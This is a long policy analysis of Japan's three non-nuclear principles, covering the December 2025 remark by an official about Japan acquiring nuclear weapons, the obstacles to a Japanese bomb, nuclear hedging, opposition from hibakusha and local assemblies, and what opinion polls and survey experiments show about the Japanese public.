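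Jiji Press' *Opposition Seeks Dismissal of Govt Official over N-Arms Remark* (2025) reports that three opposition party leaders wanted the official removed: Yoshihiko Noda of the Constitutional Democratic Party, Tetsuo Saito of Komeito, who represents a Hiroshima district, and Tomoko Tamura of the Communist Party. Noda said it was a problem that someone with such ideas was close to a prime minister who had not explicitly said she stood by the principles. Saito warned that the remark could bring international condemnation and raise regional tensions, according to Komeito's *Saito blasts senior official’s comment on nuclear weapons* (2025).

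The LDP was less united. Former defence minister Gen Nakatani called the remark "outrageous" and said Takaichi should respond appropriately, but only some LDP members asked for the official's removal. Taro Kono, another former defence minister, complained that the subject had become taboo and wanted a discussion of the advantages and disadvantages of having nuclear weapons.

Jiji reported that the government planned to watch the public reaction and wait for the matter to settle. The following May, Cha and Govella still described the adviser as unnamed. Abroad, Takaichi kept to the official position, calling for a firmer commitment to the NPT in her message to the treaty's 2026 review conference.

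The remark is poor evidence of a plan to build a bomb, since the official didn't think the government would even review the policy. It is better evidence that officials can now say such things without being punished. In October 1999 a vice-minister of defence, Shingo Nishimura, had to resign almost at once after suggesting in a magazine interview that the Diet should consider nuclear armament. In 2025 the government declined to criticise the official's remark, which was more direct than Nishimura's.

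### What stands in the way

Japan already has about 45 tons of plutonium, according to the Miami Herald, which reports that some analysts think Japan could build nuclear weapons within months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor the plutonium, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the stock could in theory supply more than 5,000. But most of it is in Britain and France, and it comes from power reactors, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to use in a weapon.

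Albessard writes that Japan has not fully mastered the metallurgy, detonation or miniaturisation needed for the weapon itself. Its engineers would have to shape plutonium metal, compress it evenly with explosives and make the device small enough for a missile.

Albessard also mentions that Japan lacks a fully working "closed" fuel cycle, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and reuse it as fuel. This seems a smaller obstacle, because a first bomb would need only a little of the plutonium Japan has already extracted. An estimate of months might be right for a single crude device, but a force that could survive an attack and strike back would take much longer. Japan would probably have to put that force on submarines because its islands are so exposed to Chinese missiles.

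The Atomic Energy Basic Act and the NPT are also obstacles, and they would make a secret programme harder to run. Albessard thinks it inconceivable that China, North Korea and Russia would fail to notice or retaliate. Japan would spend some years visibly working towards a bomb, which would give its neighbours a reason to threaten or attack it before it had one.

Japan would need American protection more than ever during the years it spent building a bomb. A government that started a programme because it distrusted the United States would therefore still have to rely on it, and might have damaged the alliance by starting. Japan could also face sanctions and lose fuel for its nuclear power stations, because foreign suppliers sell it uranium and reactor technology on condition that it uses them peacefully.

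American approval would reduce these dangers, and some American strategists favour giving it. They argue that allies with nuclear weapons would take over part of the cost of defence, or would spare the United States the risk of fighting a nuclear war on their behalf. Others see allied weapons as a last resort if the United States can no longer deter China. Donald Trump suggested as a candidate in 2016 that Japan and South Korea might need nuclear weapons, and in November 2025 the journal Foreign Affairs published an article titled "America's Allies Should Go Nuclear". Albessard replied the next month in *The Perils of “Selective Proliferation” for U.S. Allies and the Global Order* (2025), which describes the idea as a minority view in the United States that continues to attract support. If this view prevailed, Japan would have less to fear from the United States, but its neighbours would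 still pose a considerable danger while it built the weapons.

A prime minister would also need a lot of cooperation at home. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued this in 2011, using the idea of "veto players", people or organisations whose consent is needed to change a policy. The more of them there are, and the more their interests differ, the harder the policy is to change. Japanese nuclear policy involves several ministries, the regulators, the electricity companies that run the reactors, and the governors and mayors of the places with nuclear plants. Many of them have built their business or their standing with local voters on the promise that the programme is peaceful.

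This argument is convincing in peacetime, when a single governor can hold up a reactor for years, but weaker in an emergency. If China had just used a nuclear weapon, the Diet might well pass a law overriding the governors. But Japan would still lack experienced weapons designers, and it would be starting its programme at a very dangerous time.

Japanese officials studied the question in 1968, 1970 and 1995. The first two studies came soon after China's early nuclear tests and the third just after a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, so the officials had threats in mind. According to Albessard, none of the studies recommended building a bomb, and each found that the drawbacks and constraints would outweigh the benefits. He concludes that Japan's restraint is a deliberate choice and owes less to its leaders' "nuclear aversion" than people think. If he is right, the restraint may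 be sturdier than a taboo, which could weaken as memories of the war fade, but it also depends on the drawbacks continuing to outweigh the benefits.

### Whether Japan is keeping the option open

Some analysts think Japan has quietly hedged against losing American protection. "Japan's Nuclear Hedge", a 2015 article by Richard Samuels and James Schoff, describes the country as relying on that protection while keeping the ability to build a bomb if it fails. Specialists call this ability nuclear latency. It can be useful even if Japan never builds a bomb, because the United States has a reason to keep its promises to an ally that could build its own nuclear weapons.

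A fair amount of evidence supports this view. No other non-nuclear member of the NPT has developed a plutonium fuel cycle on Japan's scale, and reprocessing used fuel costs more than buying fresh uranium. Prime ministers from Nobusuke Kishi to Shinzo Abe said that Japan had the capability to make nuclear weapons. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper proposed that Japan should not possess nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to produce them.

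Albessard replies that nobody has proved there was a coordinated strategy at the top of government. Japan expanded its civilian nuclear programme after the oil crises of the 1970s to reduce its dependence on imported fuel, which is reason enough for a country with almost no oil. He also thinks people read too much into the prime ministers' statements, which may have been meant to send a signal to adversaries or to get stronger guarantees from the United States. The 1969 paper shows some officials wanted a hedge, but it was a planning document, not a cabinet decision.

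The local interests among Hymans's veto players, which would obstruct a bomb, may also explain why Japan has kept reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium despite the cost. Aomori, the prefecture that hosts the reprocessing plant, accepted used fuel on the understanding that it would be reprocessed, and has an agreement that the fuel must leave if the project fails. If the programme ended, the power companies would have nowhere to put the fuel.

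A government with a deliberate hedging strategy would have good reason not to write it down, so the lack of proof doesn't settle whether Japan has one. The gaps in Japan's knowledge are better evidence that it doesn't. A serious hedger would want to shorten the time between deciding to build a weapon and having a usable one, and would probably have worked on the parts that have no civilian use. If Albessard is right about detonation and miniaturisation, Japan has held back on those parts. Japan could still build a bomb much faster than most countries, and in that sense it has a hedge, whether or not anybody planned it.

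The war in Iran has made the energy and weapons motives even harder to separate. Kurlantzick's *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* reports that the war's effect on energy supplies has sped up a debate in Japan and South Korea about expanding nuclear power. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* describes growing doubt about American protection as an unstated motive in both countries for latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly. A new reactor or fuel plant could serve either energy supply or latency.

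### What Japan's elites think, and the effect of a South Korean bomb

In a Foreign Affairs article published on 7 May 2026, Cha and Govella respond to many past predictions that Japan would acquire nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, for example, said in 2023 that it would do so within the decade. Cha and Govella used new surveys of "strategic elites" in Japan and South Korea from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank where both hold posts. The respondents were current and former officials, members of parliament, academics, think tank experts and company executives, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026).

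Nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese respondents and 75 per cent of the South Koreans either opposed nuclear weapons for their own country or were uncertain. Those who were uncertain might be persuaded, but Govella (2026) reports in *Behind the Headlines* that a majority of the Japanese respondents were opposed outright. She thinks the media have exaggerated the momentum for nuclear weapons among Japanese decision-makers. *Breaking Bad*, an earlier CSIS survey by Cha, found that 66 per cent of South Korean elites did not favour nuclear weapons, so there is little sign of a rush to acquire them in Seoul either.

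South Korean supporters of nuclear weapons mostly wanted them to counter North Korea, while Japanese supporters worried most about the long-term American commitment, as the adviser did in December.

The elites' opposition was conditional. If either country acquired nuclear weapons, support for them in the other could rise rapidly, and might rise more than it would if the United States cut its forces in the region. Tilman Ruff, an anti-nuclear campaigner whom Ryall interviewed, fears that a Japanese bomb would make a South Korean one much more likely.

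Albessard accepts the survey's finding but doubts that a South Korean bomb would be the main trigger for a Japanese one. Japan did not go nuclear in response to the Soviet build-up or the Chinese and North Korean bombs, so he thinks it unlikely to do so in response to a friendly democracy's bomb. He adds that Japan faces a less immediate threat than South Korea, whose capital is within 100 kilometres of the North, and that South Korea has no equivalent of the legacy of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

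When China and North Korea tested nuclear weapons, Japan could turn to the United States for protection, and it did not build its own. A South Korean bomb would be different, because a close American ally with the same kind of guarantee would have decided that the guarantee was not enough. For people who worry mainly about American commitment, that could matter more than another enemy warhead. If South Korea then escaped serious punishment, Japanese politicians would also have less reason to fear sanctions and isolation.

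Survey answers about a hypothetical bomb are a rough guide to what officials would do, and these are somewhat old. CSIS finished collecting them at the end of October 2025, days after Takaichi took office and four months before the war in Iran. The United States has since moved missile defences from South Korea and Marines from Japan to the Middle East, so a new survey might well find more doubt about American protection.

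## Opposition from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the survivors

Hiroshima and Nagasaki estimate that the atomic bombs had killed about 214,000 people in the two cities by the end of 1945. The survivors, called *hibakusha*, and their supporters have opposed every proposal since 2022 to loosen the three non-nuclear principles. They have no legal means of stopping the cabinet from adopting a written exception. They can only make adopting one politically damaging, and it isn't obvious how much damage they could do.

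### The Lucky Dragon and the petition

The mass movement against nuclear weapons began after a US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. The boat was outside the declared danger zone, but the explosion was far larger than the bomb's designers expected. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some of the catch reached the markets before anyone realised it was radioactive.

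In May residents of Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, started a petition against hydrogen bombs. Women's groups took it door to door, and the organisers kept it independent of political parties. By August 1955 campaigns across Japan had gathered about 32 million signatures from a population of roughly 89 million. Hiroshima hosted the first world conference against atomic and hydrogen bombs that month, and a year later survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, their national organisation.

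Before the Lucky Dragon incident, the survivors had received little help or national attention, partly because the American occupation authorities had censored accounts of the bombings. The incident made people with no connection to Hiroshima or Nagasaki afraid that the fish they ate was contaminated, which probably helps to explain why opposition to nuclear weapons spread so widely in Japan.

Japan's movement against nuclear weapons split in the 1960s, largely over whether to condemn Soviet nuclear tests. Two organisations remain from that split. Gensuikyo is close to the Communist Party, and Gensuikin had ties to the Socialists. Both are campaigning against the written exception.

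### Allergy, taboo or calculation

"Nuclear allergy" is a popular name for the Japanese public's aversion to nuclear weapons, and sometimes to nuclear-powered ships and reactors. People who want a looser policy have often used the phrase as a complaint. An allergy is an excessive reaction to something harmless, so the phrase implies that the public is wrong.

The "nuclear taboo", a scholarly idea associated with the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald, is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is so wrong that leaders hardly consider it, even when it might help them in a war. The taboo applies to every country but concerns only the use of the weapons, so a port call by a nuclear-armed submarine would not break it.

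Nihon Hidankyo won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize partly for helping to build the taboo against using nuclear weapons through survivors' testimony, as a petition to Gifu's city assembly recalled. In December 2025, the city assembly of Matsudo, near Tokyo, went further and credited the survivors and bereaved families with preventing any use of nuclear weapons for 80 years. That claim is too strong, because fear of retaliation is an obvious alternative explanation, and the United States fought the Korean War without using nuclear weapons before most of the world had heard from any survivor. The testimony may well have made later leaders more reluctant, but nobody can measure by how much.

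Others, including Albessard, think Japan holds back mainly out of self-interest, because American nuclear weapons protect it and it would lose a great deal by building its own.

National interest explains the first two principles well, since a Japanese bomb would endanger the alliance and the fuel supply whatever the public thought. It explains the third, non-introduction, much less well. Governments from the 1960s onwards believed that visits by nuclear-armed ships served Japan's interests. They tolerated the visits but kept the arrangement secret because they feared public opposition. That opposition is therefore probably the main reason for the third principle, which is the one now in dispute.

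Opponents also argue from Japan's interests, not only from an "allergy" to nuclear weapons. Kofu's city assembly said in 2026 that deterrence does not depend on American nuclear forces visiting Japan, because these are mainly submarines and bombers that can strike from far away. It added that neighbours could use a review as an excuse to build up their own arsenals. In a petition to the city of Kiryu, a local peace committee worried about Japan's "peace brand", which it thought had helped the country recover after the war.

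### What the opponents have done since 2022

The first dispute was over Abe's idea of nuclear sharing, and its opponents had the support of Fumio Kishida, a prime minister from Hiroshima. When Maiko Tajima, an opposition member of the upper house, asked Kishida about the idea in February 2022, he called the three principles a national policy of the A-bombed nation, as Nakagawa and Higuchi reported in the Chugoku Shimbun. That August, Nagasaki's mayor, Tomihisa Taue, used his annual peace declaration to urge the government to reduce its dependence on nuclear weapons instead of discussing nuclear sharing. Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, used his 2023 declaration to criticize the theory of nuclear deterrence itself.

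Opposition became much broader after Takaichi declined in November 2025 to promise that the new security documents would keep the wording of the principles. On 20 November, Nihon Hidankyo issued a protest saying that survivors could not let Japan become "a base for nuclear war or a target of nuclear attacks", in the translation quoted by Ryall. Terumi Tanaka, a 92-year-old member, called nuclear weapons "the devil's tool". According to Hirakata's city assembly, which supported the protest, the organisation also demanded that Japan write the principles into law, join the treaty banning nuclear weapons and compensate the victims of the bombings.

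Local leaders were also opposed. Nagasaki's governor, Kengo Oishi, said that a prefecture that had suffered atomic bombing could not possibly accept a review, and Hiroshima's governor, Hidehiko Yuzaki, said that Japan must absolutely keep the principles. A draft statement in Takamatsu quoted both governors and said that the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki agreed.

Gensuikyo began a signature campaign in December 2025 and delivered a written request to Takaichi the next month, arguing that no cabinet could change the principles on its own. At a Tokyo rally on 25 November 2026, Gensuikin's co-chair, Tetsuo Kaneko, said the government's habit of settling major policies by cabinet decision was a crisis in Japanese politics, according to China News Service.

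Among the parties, the Communists objected first and most consistently. Akira Koike, head of the party's secretariat, told reporters in November 2025 that admitting American weapons could lead to more nuclear weapons in neighbouring countries, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Koike demands that PM Takaichi withdraw her intent* (2025). Yoshihiko Noda of the Constitutional Democratic Party promised that month to resist any change to the principles. Mizuho Fukushima, leader of the small Social Democratic Party, told the rally a year later that they should have no exceptions.

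Komeito's opposition matters more, because the party governed with the LDP for most of the period from 1999 to 2025. Many of its supporters belong to Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist organisation whose president called for a ban on nuclear weapons in 1957. In 2022 Komeito could object from inside the coalition. It left in October 2025, days before Takaichi became prime minister, so Tetsuo Saito and Shinichi Isa have had to make the same objection in opposition.

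### The statements from local assemblies

The clearest sign of resistance outside the two cities is the large number of *ikensho*, or opinion statements, from local assemblies. Article 99 of the Local Autonomy Act allows an assembly to send its view on a matter of public interest to the Diet or the national government, though neither has to act on it.

An assembly's statement often begins with a petition from a resident. A committee examines the petition, and the assembly then votes. In January 2026 someone petitioned Tottori's prefectural assembly for a statement because a security adviser to Takaichi had said that Japan should possess nuclear weapons, news the petitioner had at first taken for some kind of joke.

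On 6 December 2026 China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that between Takaichi's appointment and the end of October the upper house had received nearly 300 statements asking the government to uphold or respect the principles, or to make them law. CCTV attributed the figure only to Japanese sources, but it very likely comes from the upper house secretariat, which had given an earlier count to the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun. The newspaper reported on 5 August that at least 128 assemblies in 36 prefectures had sent statements by 28 July, the most since the upper house's records began in July 2000.

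By late June, Kyodo had found 82 local assemblies that had issued statements calling on the Takaichi government to uphold the non-nuclear principles, compared with at most a handful of statements under other recent governments (China News Service, *日本82个地方议会发声*, 2026). None of the statements asked for the principles to be revised, according to the same Kyodo reporting (Chen and Liang, *要求高市政府坚持“无核三原则”的日本地方议会已达82个*, 2026).

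| Counted up to | Source of the count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2026 | Upper house records, reported by Kyodo | 82 assemblies |
| 28 July 2026 | Upper house secretariat, reported by Tokyo Shimbun | At least 128 assemblies |
| End of October 2026 | Upper house, reported by CCTV | Nearly 300 statements |
| 20 November 2026 | Akahata's own survey | 500 assemblies, 569 statements |

Akahata, the Communist Party newspaper, gives the highest figure, about 28 per cent of all local assemblies. Its total was already close to 300 in April, well before the upper house had received that many. The total probably includes statements that went only to the government, or that assemblies adopted before Takaichi took office. The upper house figures are smaller but better evidence of a sudden increase.

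Campaigners encouraged this surge, and Akahata's October report attributes much of it to residents' petitions. But Communists and peace groups don't control 500 assemblies, so the statements also needed support from other members. Hiroshima's prefectural assembly adopted its statement unanimously in December 2025, as did Nagasaki's in July 2026, so local LDP members must have accepted both. In Ashiya, near Kobe, members of Komeito and Ishin jointly submitted a draft, although Ishin's national leaders want a review. Kure and Atsugi, which both have military bases, also passed statements.

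Support was sometimes narrower. Shiki, a city north of Tokyo, passed its statement by only 8 votes to 5. In Chiba, some LDP and Ishin members objected that a statement might limit the government's options.

Many of the texts are also milder than the totals suggest. Tokyo Shimbun found that some assemblies adjusted the wording to make the vote unanimous. Hiroshima's city assembly asked the Diet and the government to uphold the principles because the international situation was getting worse. Nagano's prefectural assembly mentioned China's nuclear weapons and North Korea's missile tests and made the same request. Takaichi can reply that she is upholding the principles, and could still say so after adding an exception. That reply is a weaker answer to Sendai's statement of 8 October, in which the city's assembly asked the government to state clearly in the new security documents that it would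 keep the principles, and not to change them by cabinet decision alone.

Michiru Nishida, a Nagasaki University professor who worked on arms control at the Foreign Ministry, told Tokyo Shimbun that the statements carried a certain weight and that the government had to be careful about changing a national policy. That seems about right, because the cabinet can learn more from a vote on a specific government plan than from the older non-nuclear declarations. By Kofu's count, 1,674 of Japan's 1,718 municipalities have made such a declaration, so making one must have been fairly easy.

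### How the pressure reaches a prime minister

Every August the prime minister speaks at the ceremonies in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No law requires this, but staying away would cause an outcry. The visits also include a press conference and a meeting with survivors' groups, who hand over written requests. In 2017, after Japan had refused to join the nuclear ban treaty, Koichi Kawano, a Nagasaki survivor, asked Prime Minister Shinzo Abe in person which country he was prime minister of.

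The annual ceremonies force a prime minister to take a public position on the principles in front of people who will notice any change. In 2015 Abe left the principles out of his Hiroshima speech. Survivors and opposition politicians complained, and he put them back in when he spoke in Nagasaki three days later. In August 2026 Takaichi said that Japan upheld the principles but made no promise about the future. The ceremonies can influence what a prime minister says on two days in August, but Takaichi's cabinet was due to approve the new documents in December, almost eight months before the next ceremonies.

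Cities that manage ports can also influence which warships visit. In March 1975 Kobe's city assembly resolved to refuse entry to ships carrying nuclear weapons. The city, which manages the port, began asking foreign navies to certify that each visiting warship carried none. Several navies complied. The United States refused because its policy is to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons, and its warships stayed away from Kobe for half a century.

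Kobe's rule that visiting warships must certify they carry no nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. In March 2025 the American minesweeper USS Warrior docked there without a certificate, after the Foreign Ministry told the city it had no doubt the ship was free of nuclear weapons. The national government regards the admission of foreign warships as a diplomatic matter. When Kochi prefecture tried to adopt a similar rule in 1999, the Foreign Ministry objected and the attempt failed. Kobe's method also could not do much about Yokosuka and Sasebo, where the US Navy has its own bases. Residents could protest against a nuclear-armed submarine, but the government would not need their permission to admit it.

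The electoral risk of challenging the principles is harder to judge. Large majorities support the principles in surveys, yet the LDP won a landslide in the lower-house election of February 2026, three months after Takaichi had declined to promise to keep them. Evidently many people who support the principles do not choose a party because of them. Komeito used to make the risk greater, because LDP candidates in many districts needed its supporters to win, and an LDP leader who upset Komeito over nuclear weapons could have lost seats. The end of the LDP's coalition with Komeito probably weakened the resistance more than any change in public feeling did.

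Politicians' own ties to the two cities matter too. Kishida, who is from Hiroshima, had strong personal and electoral reasons to reject nuclear sharing, and Saito represented a Hiroshima district until the February 2026 election. Takaichi's constituency is in Nara, so she does not need votes from either city. But Kishida still supported nuclear deterrence. At the G7 summit he hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders visited the peace museum and issued a statement defending nuclear weapons as a means of deterring aggression, which bitterly disappointed several survivors.

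### Where the influence runs out

The campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons shows that local statements can't force the government to change its policy. By September 2024, 688 of Japan's 1,788 local assemblies had asked the government to join the treaty, and campaigners had submitted more than 3 million signatures, according to Gensuikyo (2024). That is a larger share of assemblies than has so far defended the three principles. The government had nevertheless boycotted the treaty negotiations, and it voted against United Nations resolutions supporting the treaty six years running. In 2026 the city assembly of Mihara, in Hiroshima prefecture, noted that Japan had still not attended a meeting of the treaty's members, even as an observer.

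The movement has had more success at preventing changes than at bringing them about. To join the ban treaty, Japan would have to stop relying on American nuclear weapons, which no LDP government would consider. Keeping the non-introduction principle requires no change in policy, and its defenders can cite decades of promises by prime ministers.

The cities and survivors have less influence over what officials do in private. In September 2025 the city assembly of Shobara, in Hiroshima prefecture, protested over a reported tabletop exercise between Japanese and American officials. The scenario was a war over Taiwan in which China hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. The Japanese military side had reportedly asked the Americans several times to respond with nuclear threats of their own. This was very different from what prime ministers say in Hiroshima, and nobody outside the exercise could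 object until journalists found out about it.

### Fewer survivors

At the end of March 2025, 99,130 survivors held official hibakusha certificates, over 7,000 fewer than a year earlier. Their average age was just over 86. This decline suggests that fewer than 90,000 will be alive at the end of 2026. Some prefectures no longer have a survivors' association because the members became too old to run one.

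Evidence is mixed on whether younger people are carrying on the memory of the bombings. In a 2015 survey by the public broadcaster NHK, only about 30 per cent of people nationwide could give the date of the Hiroshima bombing, compared with 69 per cent in Hiroshima. Since 2012 Hiroshima has trained volunteers to retell the stories of individual survivors, and Nagasaki high school students have collected signatures against nuclear weapons every year since 2001. These programmes preserve the testimony, but they mostly attract people who already care. A prime minister may also find it easier to go against the wishes of trained volunteers than those of survivors.

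Hardly anyone who voted for the assembly statements of 2025 and 2026 can remember the war, so the opposition already extends beyond survivors. Hiroshima has also built institutions that don't depend on them. Mayors for Peace, which the city started in 1982, had 8,570 member cities by April 2026, 1,740 of them in Japan, according to Fukuoka's city government. The Japanese members have regularly sent the government a joint request about nuclear disarmament since 2011. The opposition will probably outlast the survivors, but it may become more routine and easier for a cabinet to ignore.

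### Whether the taboo prevents debate

Abe, Taro Kono and Shinjiro Koizumi have all complained that Japan treats nuclear policy as a taboo. In November 2025 the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said the ruling party had a responsibility to hold talks "without any sacred cows". These politicians object to a taboo on discussion, which is different from the taboo on using nuclear weapons that the survivors helped to create.

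Their complaint has some basis. Politicians have lost their jobs for raising the subject, as Shingo Nishimura did in 1999. Governments also hid the arrangements for port calls because they feared the public's reaction. A country that can't discuss what its ally's ships are carrying will find it hard to plan for a crisis.

Since 2022, though, politicians have discussed nuclear sharing and the third principle on television, in the Diet and in party committees, and most have kept their jobs. Opponents have also held debates. On 16 June 2026 two disarmament coalitions invited all the parties to discuss the revision of the security documents. According to Akahata, the LDP declined shortly beforehand, saying it had no one available, and two parties to its right, Sanseito and the Conservative Party, did not reply. Ishin attended, and its policy chief, Alex Saito, said he wanted to discuss how to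 make Japan secure while starting from the government's policy of upholding the principles.

The survivors reply to the critics that a serious debate has to include what nuclear weapons do to people. They also say that hosting the weapons would make Japan a target, a security argument that supporters of an exception have to answer. At the June debate, Akira Kawasaki of the campaign group Peace Boat proposed that the new documents include a promise to uphold the principles, describe the inhumanity of nuclear weapons, treat disarmament as a means of security and set up regular disarmament talks with China. The talks are the most ambitious of these proposals and the least within Japan's control, since Beijing would have to agree to take part.

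## What polls and survey experiments show about Japanese opinion

In most recent polls, a majority of Japanese people want to keep the three non-nuclear principles, though the share ranged from 46 to 76 per cent between August 2025 and August 2026. News reports also merge four separate questions: whether Japan should keep the principles, debate them, let in American nuclear weapons, or have its own. People who want a debate don't necessarily want a change, and people who would let in an American ship carrying nuclear weapons may still strongly oppose Japan having its own.

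### Debating, admitting and possessing

In polls taken in March 2022, soon after Abe raised nuclear sharing, most respondents said that Japan should discuss it. Yoshiko Sakurai pointed this out when the LDP heard only from opponents. Yet the Stimson Center concludes that the debate was short-lived mainly because the public had little interest in giving up Japan's non-nuclear status. These findings are compatible, because people can want an idea discussed without supporting it.

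A University of Tokyo survey separates the other questions more clearly. In *UTokyo ROLES Survey*, Goroku, Iida and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 people aged 18 to 79 how far they agreed with a series of statements between 6 and 8 August 2025. The respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers set quotas so that the sample matched the census by sex, age group and region.

About 18 per cent agreed that Japan should develop its own nuclear weapons, about 18 per cent agreed that it should host American ones, and roughly 60 per cent opposed each. People were more evenly divided on port calls. The Japanese edition, 合六, 飯田 and colleagues' *東京大学ROLES世論調査* (2025), gives the full statement: Japan should allow temporary port calls by American ships, and visits by American bombers, that may be carrying nuclear weapons. About 30 per cent agreed, about a third disagreed and the rest chose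 neither.

Only 14.5 per cent of the same sample disagreed with firmly upholding the three principles, so at least 16 per cent must have accepted port calls without objecting to the principles. The Japanese government interprets the principles as ruling out such calls. Perhaps these respondents didn't know this, or thought of the principles mainly as a promise not to build a bomb.

Opposition to Japan having nuclear weapons also persisted after one of Takaichi's advisers called for them in December 2025. Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that in a poll the following month, 62.6 per cent disagreed with the adviser, 16.7 per cent agreed and 20.7 per cent were unsure. Jiji approached 2,000 adults and got valid answers from 58.5 per cent. Even among people who supported Takaichi's cabinet, only 21.8 per cent agreed.

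Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* reports that 77 per cent of respondents in a poll published in August 2026 thought Japan should not pursue nuclear sharing.

### Why polls on keeping the principles disagree

In the same poll, 76 per cent supported keeping the principles, the highest recent figure. The Japan Association for Public Opinion Research, which Kyodo News and its member companies formed, conducted the poll in June and July 2026 and aimed to reach 3,000 adults, according to Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026). The lowest figure is from a poll by the business newspaper Nikkei at the end of November 2025, in which 46 per cent favoured upholding the principles and 39 per cent favoured reviewing them. Kuramitsu cites the Nikkei poll, dating it to December, and an Asahi Shimbun poll from August 2025 in which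 69 per cent favoured upholding the principles.

The public broadcaster NHK reached 1,205 adults by calling randomly chosen phone numbers. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：多数日本民众支持坚持“无核三原则”* (2026) reports that the poll found majority support for upholding the three non-nuclear principles, and dates it to 7–9 July 2026.

| When | Pollster | Keep | Review or disagree | Share for keeping among those who took a side |
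|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asahi Shimbun | 69% | – | – |
| August 2025 | University of Tokyo | 60.6% | 14.5% | 81% |
| Late November 2025 | Nikkei | 46% | 39% | 54% |
| December 2025 | Jiji | 46.6% | 28.2% | 62% |
| June–July 2026 | Japan Association for Public Opinion Research | 76% | – | – |
| July 2026 | NHK | 59% | 33% | 64% |

The Kioicho Strategy Institute also published a poll in August 2026, in which opinion split about evenly.

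The last column of the table excludes everyone who chose a middle answer or gave none, which changes the results considerably. The University of Tokyo and NHK found nearly the same share of people in favour of keeping the principles, but NHK found more than twice as many against. A quarter of the university's respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree", whereas only 8 per cent of NHK's took no position. Nikkei and Jiji also found similar support for the principles and differ mainly on how many people want a review.

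The wording of the questions probably explains most of the remaining gap. The university asked people whether they agreed with a statement that listed all three principles and said Japan should "firmly uphold" them. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, especially when they sound respectable and nobody mentions an alternative. Nikkei and Jiji offered a review as the alternative to keeping the principles, which people can easily choose without having decided what the review should conclude. Jiji's question also drew attention to the third principle, which is easier to give up than a promise not to build a bomb.

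Timing may also have affected the results, since Nikkei and Jiji polled within weeks of Takaichi declining to promise that she would keep the wording of the principles. Some supporters of a popular prime minister are likely to follow her when she reopens a settled question. The anniversaries of the bombings seem to matter less. Goroku and colleagues found 63 per cent support for upholding the principles in February 2025 and 61 per cent in the week of the Hiroshima anniversary that August.

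The pollsters also reached people in different ways. Online panels include only people who signed up to answer surveys, and telephone polls miss people who don't pick up. NHK's result is perhaps the most useful because it called random phone numbers and few people avoided the question. It suggests that roughly three people want to keep the principles for every two who don't or aren't sure.

All of these polls were taken before the reports of November 2026, so none measured opinion on the government's plan for a written exception. Some of the 76 per cent who want to keep the principles might accept an exception for emergencies and others might not, so both sides could claim that figure. Respondents who chose "the current policy" in Jiji's poll may not have known that it already includes Okada's 2010 statement.

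### "Ambivalent Japan"

"Ambivalent Japan", by Nobumasa Akiyama, Y. Ohara and Y. Matsushita (*The Nonproliferation Review*, 2025), is the most thorough attempt to explain these answers. Akiyama describes the study's method in *Talking Points*, the edited text of a May 2026 lecture in New York.

In 2023 the researchers surveyed 1,200 randomly selected people online. Before answering any questions, each person read a short, randomly assigned article. One article emphasised rising nuclear threats, one questioned the credibility of the alliance with the United States, one questioned the credibility of nuclear deterrence, and one set out the moral case against nuclear weapons, the "nuclear taboo". A control group read something unrelated.

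Nearly 67 per cent of the respondents considered nuclear disarmament a high priority for Japanese foreign policy, and nearly 70 per cent opposed Japan acquiring nuclear weapons. Nearly 87 per cent also considered the US alliance critical to national security, and a similar share thought the American nuclear umbrella was important. Albessard puts support for disarmament efforts at 66.8 per cent and support for keeping extended deterrence at 85 per cent.

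The two groups must overlap heavily. Only 15 per cent of the sample did not want to keep extended deterrence, so even if all of them supported disarmament, nearly 52 per cent of the sample would still have wanted both. Most respondents therefore held both of the views that Sato combined in his four pillars, and politicians are wrong to treat the public as divided into an anti-nuclear camp and a pro-umbrella camp.

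Akiyama sees no contradiction in this, because people can rely on American nuclear weapons now and still hope that everyone will give them up later. But he thinks Japan has to do more to connect the two. Some of the support for disarmament may also be for steps that demand fairly little of Japan. When asked what Japan should do to promote disarmament, 50.7 per cent put first passing on the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would not require the country to give up any protection.

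Support for deterrence also has limits. More than 80 per cent of respondents considered the nuclear forces of China, North Korea and Russia a threat, and half named China as the biggest. Yet only 19 per cent thought the United States should retaliate with nuclear weapons if someone attacked Japan. This surprised Akiyama, who attributes it to the public's aversion to the use of force.

An earlier survey supports the same conclusion. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) cites a simulated crisis that Herzog and two other researchers presented to a representative sample in 2018. In it, 85 per cent of Japanese respondents would not support American use of nuclear weapons against North Korea, even after a North Korean nuclear strike on Japan.

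Most people thus want the protection of a nuclear threat that they would not want anyone to carry out. These views can be compatible, because a deterrent is meant to prevent the need to use it. They would still be awkward for a Japanese government in a war. If the American president asked Tokyo's opinion on a nuclear strike, ministers could not assume that voters who support the US nuclear umbrella would approve of the strike.

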